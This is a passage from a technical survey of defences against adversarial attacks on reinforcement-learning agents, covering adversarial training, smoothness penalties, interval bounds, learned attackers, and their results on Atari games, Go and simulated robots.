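In a two-player game, an attacker can hold the victim's policy fixed and train an opponent against it. The opponent makes only legal moves, which change what the victim sees. Zhang and colleagues credit Gleave and colleagues with an early attack of this kind in 2019. The attacker needs no access to the victim's inputs and computes no perturbation, so the time limit on altering observations doesn't apply.

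*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) applied the idea to KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. It describes an opponent that wins by getting KataGo to mishandle a group of stones that forms a ring. The opponent can win even when KataGo's search makes 10 million visits to possible positions per move, so more search is not a reliable defence. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

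KataGo's developers then added positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained the old opponent further against the updated networks, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this new attack too. Another round of training produced an opponent that won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Both rates are lower than the original attack achieved against a network without this training, so the defence had made the attack harder. But it had not removed the weakness by mid-2024, and the attackers could start each time from an opponent they already had.

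## Training agents with perturbed observations, smoothness penalties and output bounds

Just as KataGo's developers trained it on attacks, a designer can defend an agent against altered observations by attacking it while it learns. Researchers call this adversarial training. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it for image classifiers, the designer looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

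$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, s+\eta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the same problem the attacker solves, and the designer has to solve it for every training observation. The defences below differ mainly in how they handle it. Some use gradient steps to search for a bad perturbation, and others calculate a limit on how bad any perturbation could be.

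### What the search costs

An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass for each observation. An attack with $k$ gradient steps adds $k$ more of each, which multiplies the number of passes by $k+1$. The table shows the time added by attacking 6 million observations one by one as the agent plays, assuming the 1.3 ms per step that Tekgul and colleagues measured for a Pong agent.

| Attack during training | Passes per observation | Extra time |
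|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| FGSM | 2 | 2.2 hours |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 22 hours |
| PGD, 40 steps | 41 | 87 hours |

A DQN agent also learns from stored observations and uses each one many times. If training takes 6 million updates on batches of 32, a designer who perturbs the stored observations has to compute 192 million perturbations. A graphics card processes each batch in parallel, so the time rises more slowly than the count, but ten gradient steps take about ten times as much computation as one.

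Training in a simulator has no real-time deadline, but designers still have a strong reason to stop after one gradient step, because training requires many perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues devised the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to generate adversarial examples quickly enough for training.

### Retraining on attacked frames

Kos and Song first trained an A3C agent to play Pong well, then continued training it while perturbing every frame with either random noise or FGSM at a budget of 0.001 or 0.005. After retraining with FGSM, the agent could withstand FGSM attacks, including at budgets much larger or smaller than the one used in training. Retraining with random noise also helped, though perhaps less.

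Kos and Song also mapped which action the network chose as they moved a single frame in the direction of the attack and in a random direction. The map was divided into many small regions before retraining and seemed even more fragmented afterwards. The agent had therefore learned to resist FGSM without its policy becoming smooth, so a better search could still find small perturbations that lead to wrong actions. Kos and Song warn that optimisation-based attacks might still succeed, but they consider these extremely slow. Carlini–Wagner is that slow, but ten-step PGD can be computed within the duration of one Pong frame.

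Tests with stronger attacks were much less encouraging. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports on DQN agents trained with half of their frames under attack. In Pong, this training lowered the return without an attack from 21 to 10.1, and ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255 still reduced the return to −21. In RoadRunner, the agent scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 under PGD.

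In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer and colleagues warn that adversarial training can prevent a DQN agent from learning to play at all. They take this from earlier studies and do not test it themselves. A likely reason is that the agent produces its own training data. A photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" when someone perturbs it. A DQN agent instead learns from the target

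$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which contains its own estimates. If an attack disrupts the agent early on, the agent plays badly and rarely sees a reward, and errors in its Q-values then spread to the targets for earlier states.

Their solution, RS-DQN, separates the two jobs. One network learns Q-values in the ordinary way from unperturbed observations. A second, the student, plays the game and learns to copy the first network's choice even when its own input is under attack. Its loss is

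$$-\log \pi_{\text{student}}\big(a^* \mid s+\eta\big), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

The target action comes from the unperturbed observation, so it works like a classifier's label. The perturbation $\eta$ comes from a single gradient step with a budget of about 1/255. The table gives average returns over 15 games.

| Agent and attack | Freeway | Pong | Boxing | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
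| DQN, no attack | 33.0 | 20.2 | 95.9 | 222 | 9,407 |
| DQN, PGD, 50 steps | 0.0 | −21.0 | 3.8 | 3 | 0 |
| RS-DQN, no attack | 29.3 | 16.7 | 93.3 | 113 | 11,920 |
| RS-DQN, 1 step | 28.4 | 16.2 | 62.9 | 97 | 11,560 |
| RS-DQN, PGD, 50 steps | 28.1 | 16.8 | 66.9 | 160 | 7,660 |

Training on single-step perturbations protected the student about as well against a 50-step attack as against a single-step one, with a modest drop in performance in Freeway and Pong. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, returns varied so much between games that the differences between the RS-DQN rows mean little. The 50-step attack was also weaker than it sounds, because each step was only a fiftieth of the perturbation budget. The budget was so small that one step may produce nearly the same perturbation as fifty.

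### Penalising how far the policy moves

The 2020 paper that introduced the state-adversarial MDP takes a different approach. Its agents act on true observations throughout training, so they collect normal experience. Each update then adds a penalty for any perturbation within the budget that would change the policy. The full loss is the ordinary one plus $\kappa R$, where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. For DQN,

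$$R = \sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

The expression in square brackets is positive if the altered observation $\hat s$ makes some other action look better than the preferred action $a^*$. The penalty stops shrinking once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ for every altered observation within the budget.

PPO agents for robots choose an action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$. With a single action dimension and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is

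$$R = \frac12 \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left(\frac{\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

A perturbation that shifts the mean by one standard deviation gives a penalty of 0.5, and a shift of two gives a penalty of 2. The designer has to either search for the worst $\hat s$ by adding noise and taking several steps (ten in these experiments), as in the MAD attack, or replace the maximum with a calculated upper bound.

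*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* calls the resulting agents SA-DQN and SA-PPO. The next table gives each PPO agent's return without an attack and then under the strongest of five attacks: random noise, lowering the value of the observation, MAD, Robust Sarsa, and a mixture of MAD and Robust Sarsa.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
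|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Adversarial, half of steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| SA-PPO, gradient search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, bounds | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Plain adversarial training ruined the performance of all three agents. But the training attack used the flawed objective described earlier, perturbing observations to lower the value function's estimates, so the result is better evidence against this version of adversarial training than against the method in general. SA-PPO's penalty raised the return under attack on every robot and lowered the return without an attack on only one, by 3%. On Humanoid, whose observations contain 376 numbers, it raised the return without an attack by more than a fifth. On the other two robots, SA-PPO still lost about half of its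 return or more under attack.

Training with gradient search produced more robust agents here, but training with bounds worked better for DQN. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN trained with bounds scored 44,732 under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 20,402 when trained with gradient search.

### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes training on an upper bound as an alternative to training on perturbed inputs. Such a bound covers every perturbation within the budget, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found no successful perturbation.

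The simplest method passes a range of values through the network in place of a single value. In an invented example, the observation is one number, $x = 0.5$, and the budget is 0.1. Two neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x-0.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 1-x).$$

The network outputs $Q(\text{left}) = h_1 + h_2$ and $Q(\text{right}) = 0.8$. Without an attack, both neurons equal 0.5, so "left" wins by 1.0 to 0.8. The bounds follow layer by layer:

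1. The attacker can place $x$ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.
2. So $h_1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and $h_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts $Q(\text{left})$ between 0.7 and 1.3.

The lower bound of 0.7 is below 0.8, so the calculation cannot rule out a switch to "right". But no attack in this range can cause that switch, because $h_1 + h_2 = x + 0.5$, which never falls below 0.9. The interval method gives a looser bound because it is calculated as if each neuron could take its worst value independently, although a change that lowers $h_1$ raises $h_2$.

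Computing the lower and upper bounds takes about two forward passes, which is comparable to one gradient step. However, the bounds get looser with each layer. For ordinary DQN agents on Atari, they did not guarantee any action at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The designer therefore has to train the network to have tight bounds.

Training on output bounds can lower the return. When *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained the student on interval bounds instead of FGSM, the average Pong return without an attack fell to 5.1, compared with 20.2 for DQN. SA-DQN calculated bounds with a tighter but slower method. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SA-DQN with plain intervals scored 0 in BankHeist even without an attack.

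### RADIAL: penalising overlap that matters

RADIAL, the defence that held in Pong under FGSM but failed under PGD in the ACADIA study, uses plain intervals. Oikarinen and colleagues reason that an attacker who makes the agent swap one good action for another does little harm. They therefore weight each possible swap by how much it would cost. With $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ for the upper and lower bounds and $a$ for the action taken, the penalty for DQN is

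$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{y} d_y\,\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y) - \underline Q(s,a) + \tfrac12 d_y\big), \qquad d_y = \max\big(0,\ Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big).$$

In the two-neuron example, $d$ is 0.2 for "right", and the penalty is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.04. If "right" had a Q-value of 0.99, its range would overlap more with that of "left", but the penalty would be only about 0.003 because switching to "right" would sacrifice almost no expected reward.

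SA-DQN instead requires the same lead, which Oikarinen and colleagues give as 1, however close the actions' true values are. If two actions are really worth 1.0 and 0.8, the agent can meet this requirement only by distorting its estimates. In a Freeway episode they examined, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values.

RADIAL starts from an ordinary trained agent and slowly raises the perturbation budget from 0 to 1/255. The table shows DQN returns under ten-step PGD. Both defended agents were trained with a budget of 1/255.

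| Game and agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −20 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway, ordinary | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway, RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist, ordinary | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
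| BankHeist, RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner, ordinary | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

Both defences worked almost perfectly against this attack when perturbations stayed within the training budget, with little or no downside. Performance can drop abruptly when perturbations exceed that budget. SA-DQN won every point in Pong at 3/255 but lost nearly every point at 5/255.

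An A3C agent with no defence kept a perfect score in Pong under perturbations of up to 3/255. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to its pooling layers, which dampen small changes in the image, and partly to its more random training.

RADIAL's results depend on the factor of ½ in its penalty. With ¼, the RoadRunner return without an attack fell from 44,495 to 20,385. With ¾, it was 4,870 both without an attack and under every attack. An agent that ignores its observations would produce the same pattern, so a return that never changes under attack can be a sign that training has failed.

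For robots, RADIAL raises the lowest probability that an attacker could give to good actions and reduces the highest probability it could give to bad ones. On Walker2d, the agent's return was 5,252 without an attack and 4,475 under MAD with a budget of 0.075. These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because MAD was a weak attack on this robot in the earlier comparison.

### WocaR: avoiding situations that an attacker can exploit

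A smooth policy can still lead the agent into places where one wrong action is disastrous. The delivery robot from the earlier example faces this problem if the road is closed. The bridge is worth 9 and the detour 8, so an ordinary agent takes the bridge, where a single forced turn makes the robot fall. Smoothing makes that turn harder to force but doesn't make the robot avoid the bridge.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, address this with WocaR, which estimates the return that the agent would earn under the strongest attack. It first uses output bounds to find $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$, the set of actions that some perturbation might cause in the next state $s'$. A second critic, $\underline Q$, then learns from the target

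$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline Q(s',a').$$

WocaR's target assumes that the agent next takes the worst action an attacker could force, whereas an ordinary DQN target assumes the agent's best action. Because the calculation repeats at every step, the danger on the bridge lowers the estimate for entering it. The agent trains to score well on both the ordinary and the worst-case estimates. With enough weight on the worst-case estimate, the robot takes the detour. WocaR also applies a smoothness penalty, with more weight on states where the choice of action matters most.

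The bounds may include actions that no attacker could cause, such as "right" in the two-neuron example. The estimate is then too low, and the agent may avoid safe situations.

WocaR trains no attacker and reuses the agent's recorded experience. On a simulated walker, Liang and colleagues compared it with PA-ATLA, which trains the agent and an attacker in turn. WocaR used about half the training samples and running time, and its agent earned 20% more return under the strongest attack. The WocaR agent lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker.

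### CAR-DQN: reducing the largest error

Li and colleagues argue that agents fail because their Q-values are inaccurate at a few observations, so they propose training on the largest Bellman error instead of the average. The Bellman error is the gap between $Q(s,a)$ and the target it should match. Suppose an agent visits 10,000 observations, and the error is 0.01 at all of them except one, where it is 5. The mean squared error is only 0.0026, so ordinary training has little left to correct. But an attacker who can make other observations look like that one can exploit the large error repeatedly.

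CAR-DQN therefore aims to minimise

$$\max_{s,a}\ \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] - Q(s,a)\,\Big|$$

over the states that the agent reaches. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large task, so the method uses a substitute that compares the target from the true observation with the network's Q-value at the worst perturbed one.

The substitute has a weakness, which Li and colleagues analyse in their 2025 paper. The perturbed observation could also occur as a true state, and its correct target might then be different. If $L_{\text{train}}$ is the substitute loss and $L_{\text{diff}}$ measures the difference between targets, the real objective $L$ satisfies

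$$|L_{\text{train}} - L_{\text{diff}}| \;\le\; L \;\le\; L_{\text{train}} + L_{\text{diff}}.$$

If the substitute loss is 0.01 and the difference is 0.5, the real objective is between 0.49 and 0.51, even though training appears nearly finished. The paper identifies this as a possible source of instability. It also extends the method to PPO.

### Training time

| Atari agent | Graphics card | Hours |
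|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | GTX 1080 Ti | 15 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | GTX 1080 Ti | 40 |
| SA-DQN, bounds | GTX 1080 Ti | 50 |
| SA-DQN | RTX 2080 | 35 |
| RADIAL, including ordinary training | RTX 2080 | 17 |

RADIAL trained in half the time SA-DQN took on the same machine, partly because of its loss function and partly because it uses fewer observations per step. RADIAL updates its network on 128 observations after every eighth step, an average of 16 per step, while SA-DQN's published algorithm updates on 32 after every step. On newer games with randomly generated levels, Oikarinen and colleagues needed about 8 hours to train a RADIAL agent and 4 to train an ordinary one.

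These defences don't slow the agent's responses, because they don't make the trained network any larger. The attacker therefore has the same time limit as before.

### Lost return when nobody attacks

Most deployed agents will rarely or never be attacked, so a defence that lowers their normal return can also lower their average return. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, published in December 2025, measured how much normal return is lost by agents that maximise their return under the strongest perturbations. The table gives the lowest return across six attacks, including Robust Sarsa and both kinds of trained attacker. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often an attack would have to occur for the robust agent to have the higher average return.

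| Robot | Ordinary: no attack / worst | Robust: no attack / worst | Break-even share of attacked episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 44% |

The robust agents would be a poor choice almost anywhere if only average return mattered. A designer might still prefer them where a single failure is very serious, because a fall that damages a robot may matter far more than the reward lost in that fall.

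The paper argues that this trade-off between return and robustness comes from the training process, not the task. It accepts Li and colleagues' result that the best ordinary policy and the best robust policy coincide if no perturbation changes which action is truly best. But training improves a policy in small steps and can stop at any point where no small change helps. Ordinary training tends to stop at policies with high returns that are easy to attack. Training against the strongest attacker creates many more stopping points, where the policies are robust but have low returns. In a toy task with two states, the robust policy's improvement over the worst possible policy was less than half the ordinary policy's.

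The proposed remedy, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training and mixes in ordinary training. In the paper's experiments, it consistently outperforms training against the strongest attacker. The explanation also fits the earlier results for SA-PPO and RADIAL. Both methods raise the perturbation budget gradually and keep the ordinary objective in the loss, and their agents often lose little or no return.

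Some of the loss is unavoidable when the assumption fails. In the grid task described earlier, an agent whose position reading may be wrong has to stay farther from the traps. The delivery robot likewise loses one point by taking the detour.

Robust training may also lower an agent's return less in new environments than in the ones used for training. In the platform game CoinRun, Oikarinen and colleagues found that RADIAL lowered the return from 8.3 to 7.1 on the training levels. On new levels, agents trained with and without RADIAL both scored about 6.7.

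### Brightness, blur and tilted images

A per-pixel budget covers only some of the changes an agent may encounter. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested SA-DQN and RADIAL agents on simple changes to the whole image, which require no knowledge of the network. The table gives the loss of return in BankHeist, from 0 (none) to 1 (total).

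| Change | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Rotation by 1.4 degrees | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Shift by one pixel each way | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Robust training gave almost no protection here, except that blur did not affect SA-DQN. A rotation or shift can change the pixels at an object's edge from dark to bright, far more than a budget of 1/255 allows, so these failures don't contradict the robustness claimed for the defences.

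Korkmaz also makes the stronger claim that robustly trained agents are more fragile than ordinary ones. Tests that vary the size of the change support this, though the table doesn't. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 units made a robustly trained agent's performance collapse but hardly affected an ordinary agent's. Korkmaz suggests that training against fine-grained perturbations makes agents more sensitive to broad, smooth changes.

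The lower end of that range is surprising because, if the units are grey levels, brightening every pixel by 3.1 is a perturbation of about 3/255, and the defended agents mostly withstood ten-step PGD at that size. Either PGD failed to find a very simple perturbation, or the two studies differed in their agents or in how they processed the images. A tester can easily settle this by adding uniform brightness changes to the list of attacks.

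Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only perturbations within a norm budget, and they propose extending it to changes in brightness and contrast. Until designers extend it, an attacker with no time to compute a gradient can instead tilt the camera by a degree or two, which takes no computation between decisions.

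## Training agents against a learned attacker

A smoothness penalty limits how far a perturbation can move the policy at each step, but it doesn't give the agent practice at recovering when an attack succeeds. The agent can get that practice by training against a second network that learns to attack it at the same time.

### Alternating training

Zhang and colleagues built a defence called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) from the trained attacker they had used to make simulated robots walk backwards.

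1. Start with an untrained agent and an untrained attacker.
2. Freeze the attacker. Run the agent on perturbed observations for one batch, and use PPO to raise its return.
3. Freeze the agent. Run the attacker for one batch, and use PPO to lower the agent's return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In step 2, the agent's value function also learns from the perturbed observations. In a simulator, it could learn from the true observations instead, but Zhang and colleagues found that this made the agents worse.

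### Why memory helps

When the attacker is held fixed, the agent's task becomes a partially observable MDP, because each observation is only partial evidence of the true state. The best policy then usually depends on past observations and actions. Suppose a robot knows that it was on square 5 and has just moved one square right. If its position reading is 7, the reading must be false, but an agent without memory would act as if it were on square 7.

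In the earlier grid task with traps, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with memory against one fixed attacker. It needed only eight memory states to earn almost the full reward. This result is a best case, because the attacker could not adapt to the new policy.

Such calculations are infeasible for the robots, so the researchers gave the agent an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. The table shows returns without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks, one of which used newly trained attackers. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

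| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO, memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
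| ATLA, memory and smoothness penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory alone gave little protection, but adding it to training against an attacker helped on every robot. The smoothness penalty made the largest difference on Ant, whose many inputs probably made ATLA's attacker weak during training.

The full combination was the most robust on all four robots. When there was no attack, it lowered the return by 6% to 14% on three of them and raised it slightly on Hopper. A stronger smoothness penalty could not replace training against the attacker on Hopper. At the strongest setting tested, SA-PPO's return fell to 1,436 even without an attack.

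### Disturbance forces and changed physics

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) had already used alternating training for a different purpose in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, to train agents that would keep working when a robot's mass or friction differed from the simulator's. Their attacker pushes the robot's body and leaves its observations alone. Extra friction acts like a force against the direction of motion, so an agent that can handle the attacker's forces should also handle a rougher floor.

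In Hopper, the attacker pushes the foot, and in HalfCheetah it pushes the torso and both feet. In a pole-balancing task, the attacker learned to push a tilted pole further over when the cart was standing still. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the attacker pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up more to keep the pole from falling.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task with this method and 50 with ordinary TRPO. When they changed the mass or friction after training, the agents trained against forces usually kept more of their return. Without any disturbance, the best of these agents earned 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary agent, and 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,418. On Hopper and Swimmer, the best ordinary agent earned about 1% more.

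An agent trained to withstand forces may still fail when its observations are false. During that training it always sees its true state, so a frozen attacker is part of the physics and the task remains an ordinary MDP. The agent learns to regain its balance from accurate joint readings, which does not prepare it for wrong ones. Training only on false readings also leaves a gap, since the agent gets no practice on a slippery floor.

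### Cycling between attackers

Training the agent and the attacker in turn can produce a cycle in which neither improves. In a hypothetical example, a robot earns 1 point for getting through either of two doors, and the attacker can block one door per episode. If the attacker has learned to block the left door, the agent learns to use the right one. The attacker then switches to the right door, and the agent goes back to the left. Whenever training stops, a new attacker can learn to block the door the agent uses and hold its score to 0. An agent that picks a door at random would earn 0.5 on average, whichever door the attacker blocks.

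ATLA's training results may show signs of this. On Walker2d, the return under the Robust Sarsa attack was 1,744 after 40% of training, 739 after 60% and 3,239 at the end. The dip could also be ordinary variation.

*Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces GRAD, a method that addresses cycling by keeping old opponents. GRAD stores every agent and attacker it has trained and records how each agent performs against each attacker. It uses these results to compute the best random mixture for each side, then trains a new agent against the mixture of attackers and a new attacker against the mixture of agents. In the door example, it would store an agent for each door and choose between them with equal probability. Liang, Sun and colleagues prove that GRAD comes close to an equilibrium when episodes have a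 fixed length and the agent has a finite list of actions. The proof doesn't cover their robots, which have continuous actions.

GRAD also addresses excessive caution. An ordinary attacker can push an observation as far as the budget allows in one direction and reverse it completely at the next step. Liang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because real disturbances such as wind change gradually, and preparing for it can make an agent too cautious. They therefore add a second limit, on how much the perturbation may change between steps:

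$$\|\eta_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|\eta_{t+1}-\eta_t\| \le \bar\epsilon.$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon = \epsilon/5$, so a complete reversal takes at least ten steps.

Surprisingly, WocaR agents, which train on worst-case estimates, did worse against the attacker limited to slowly changing perturbations than against less restricted ones. The limit cannot make an optimal attacker stronger, since an attacker without it could also choose slowly changing perturbations. Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit makes good attacks easier to find. If so, tests with unrestricted attackers had overestimated how robust these agents were.

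The next table shows returns under a variant in which each new perturbation must stay close to the average of the attacker's last ten. PA-ATLA is ATLA with the PA-AD attacker, which combines a trained director with a gradient step.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
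| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD did best on every robot, but it also trained longer. It used 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA baselines used 2 million or 10 million depending on the task. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra training.

Liang and colleagues also changed the robots' physics after training. With stiffer joints, GRAD's return fell from 3,482 to 2,692 on Hopper and from 4,359 to 4,204 on Walker2d. When they restricted a motor in HalfCheetah's back, GRAD's return fell from 6,047 to 1,369. In all three tests, GRAD still did slightly better than RNAC, a method designed for changed dynamics.

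Training against a group of attackers can also help agents withstand physical disturbances. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains several attackers at once and updates only those that currently do the most damage. When all of them were updated, the agent performed badly, even against the strongest attacker in its own training group.

### Choosing among several policies while running

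A single robust policy has to be cautious even when nobody is attacking. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead train several policies and let the agent switch between them. In the delivery example with the road closed, a policy that takes the bridge earns 9 without an attack and 0 under the strongest attack, while the detour always earns 8. The bridge is better on average if fewer than one episode in nine is under attack. A robot that keeps both policies can learn from experience which to use.

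Their method, PROTECTED, draws one policy at the start of each episode and then raises the probability of policies that have earned high returns. With $K$ policies, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, its average shortfall after $T$ episodes, compared with the best single policy in the set, is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \log K}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 20% of the highest possible return. In the experiments, the agent reliably found its best policy within 800 episodes. If an episode has 1,000 steps of 8 ms, 800 episodes take almost two hours of walking. The agent also cannot switch policies during an episode, so PROTECTED doesn't help a robot that has to survive its first attack.

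The set must contain a good policy for each likely attacker. During training, PROTECTED therefore searches for a new policy that does better against some attacker than every policy already in the set. Liu and colleagues prove that some tasks with only two states and two actions need at least $2^H$ policies to come close to the best possible result. On the simulated robots, three policies were enough to outperform the earlier defences.

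### When the attacker is too strong

An attacker that always wins is useless for training. If a robot falls within a second whatever it does, all its actions lead to about the same return, so it can't learn which ones are better. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make training unstable and can make the task impossible. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that disturbances can also become too aggressive if the attacker learns faster than the agent.

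*Taming the Adversary* proposes scoring disturbances by the total cost they cause divided by their total squared size. Suppose a disturbance of size 1 causes a cost of 10 and one of size 3 causes a cost of 45. The scores are 10/1² = 10 and 45/3² = 5, so the attacker chooses the smaller disturbance.

Another solution is to start with weak attacks and strengthen them during training. GRAD raises both of its limits from zero during the first half of training. *LiRA* (2024) adjusts the attack strength automatically. In an experiment with a walking robot, it kept disturbances at the level of ordinary noise for the first half of training and then increased them. The robot learned to relax its joints and walk in the direction of a strong push.

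These methods adjust the strength of the disturbance over time or as a whole. But the harm a perturbation does also depends on where the agent is, as in the narrow bridge example described earlier.

### Reward-preserving attacks

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2026, sets the strength separately for each situation. Let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best return available without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best available under the strongest attack. An attack is allowed only if an agent that has adapted to it can still earn

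$$Q_{\text{attacked}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

The attacker may use any attack within the budget when $\alpha = 0$, but when $\alpha = 1$, its attacks must not reduce what a well-adapted agent can earn.

The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how cautious the agent becomes. On the bridge, the clean and worst values are 9 and 0, so with $\alpha = 0.6$ the attacker must leave the bridge a value of at least 5.4. The detour is worth 8 in either case, so the robot learns to take it. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the bridge keeps a value of at least 8.1, so the robot learns to cross it.

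Nobody can compute these values exactly for a large task, so the method estimates them with trained networks. For an attack on observations, the method works as follows.

1. Choose the direction of the perturbation with one gradient step, for example by following the critic's gradient back through the policy.
2. Use a second critic to predict the return for 40 attack sizes. The largest is 0.3, and each of the others is 25% smaller than the one before.
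3. Find the largest size that leaves the predicted return above the required level.
4. Draw the actual size at random, so that 99% of draws fall below that size.

The predictions are for a slowly updated copy of the agent, used in place of the best policy, which is unknown. In step 4, the attack's size is drawn from an exponential distribution whose average is about a fifth of the largest allowed size, so most training attacks are much weaker than the limit.

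The experiments started with a SAC agent that had already learned to run in HalfCheetah and trained it against attacks for another 30 million steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained with a constant attack size did well mainly at that size. Drawing the size uniformly from a range gave broader protection. In the main comparison, though, the reward-preserving agent had higher returns at every attack size and without an attack. In other tests, agents trained for one size were sometimes slightly better at that size.

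This evidence is promising but limited. It covers one robot, with three training runs per setting, and only attacks on observations. The test perturbations were single gradient steps or random noise, so the results don't show how well the agent would perform against an iterative attack or an attacker trained on whole episodes.

### Training cost

Training an attacker requires extra experience, while a smoothness penalty reuses the observations the agent collects anyway. The table gives the number of training steps for each method. The smaller robots are Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

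| Method | Smaller robots | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and SA-PPO | 2 million | 10 million |
| ATLA | 5 million | 10 million |
| GRAD | 10 million | 20 million |

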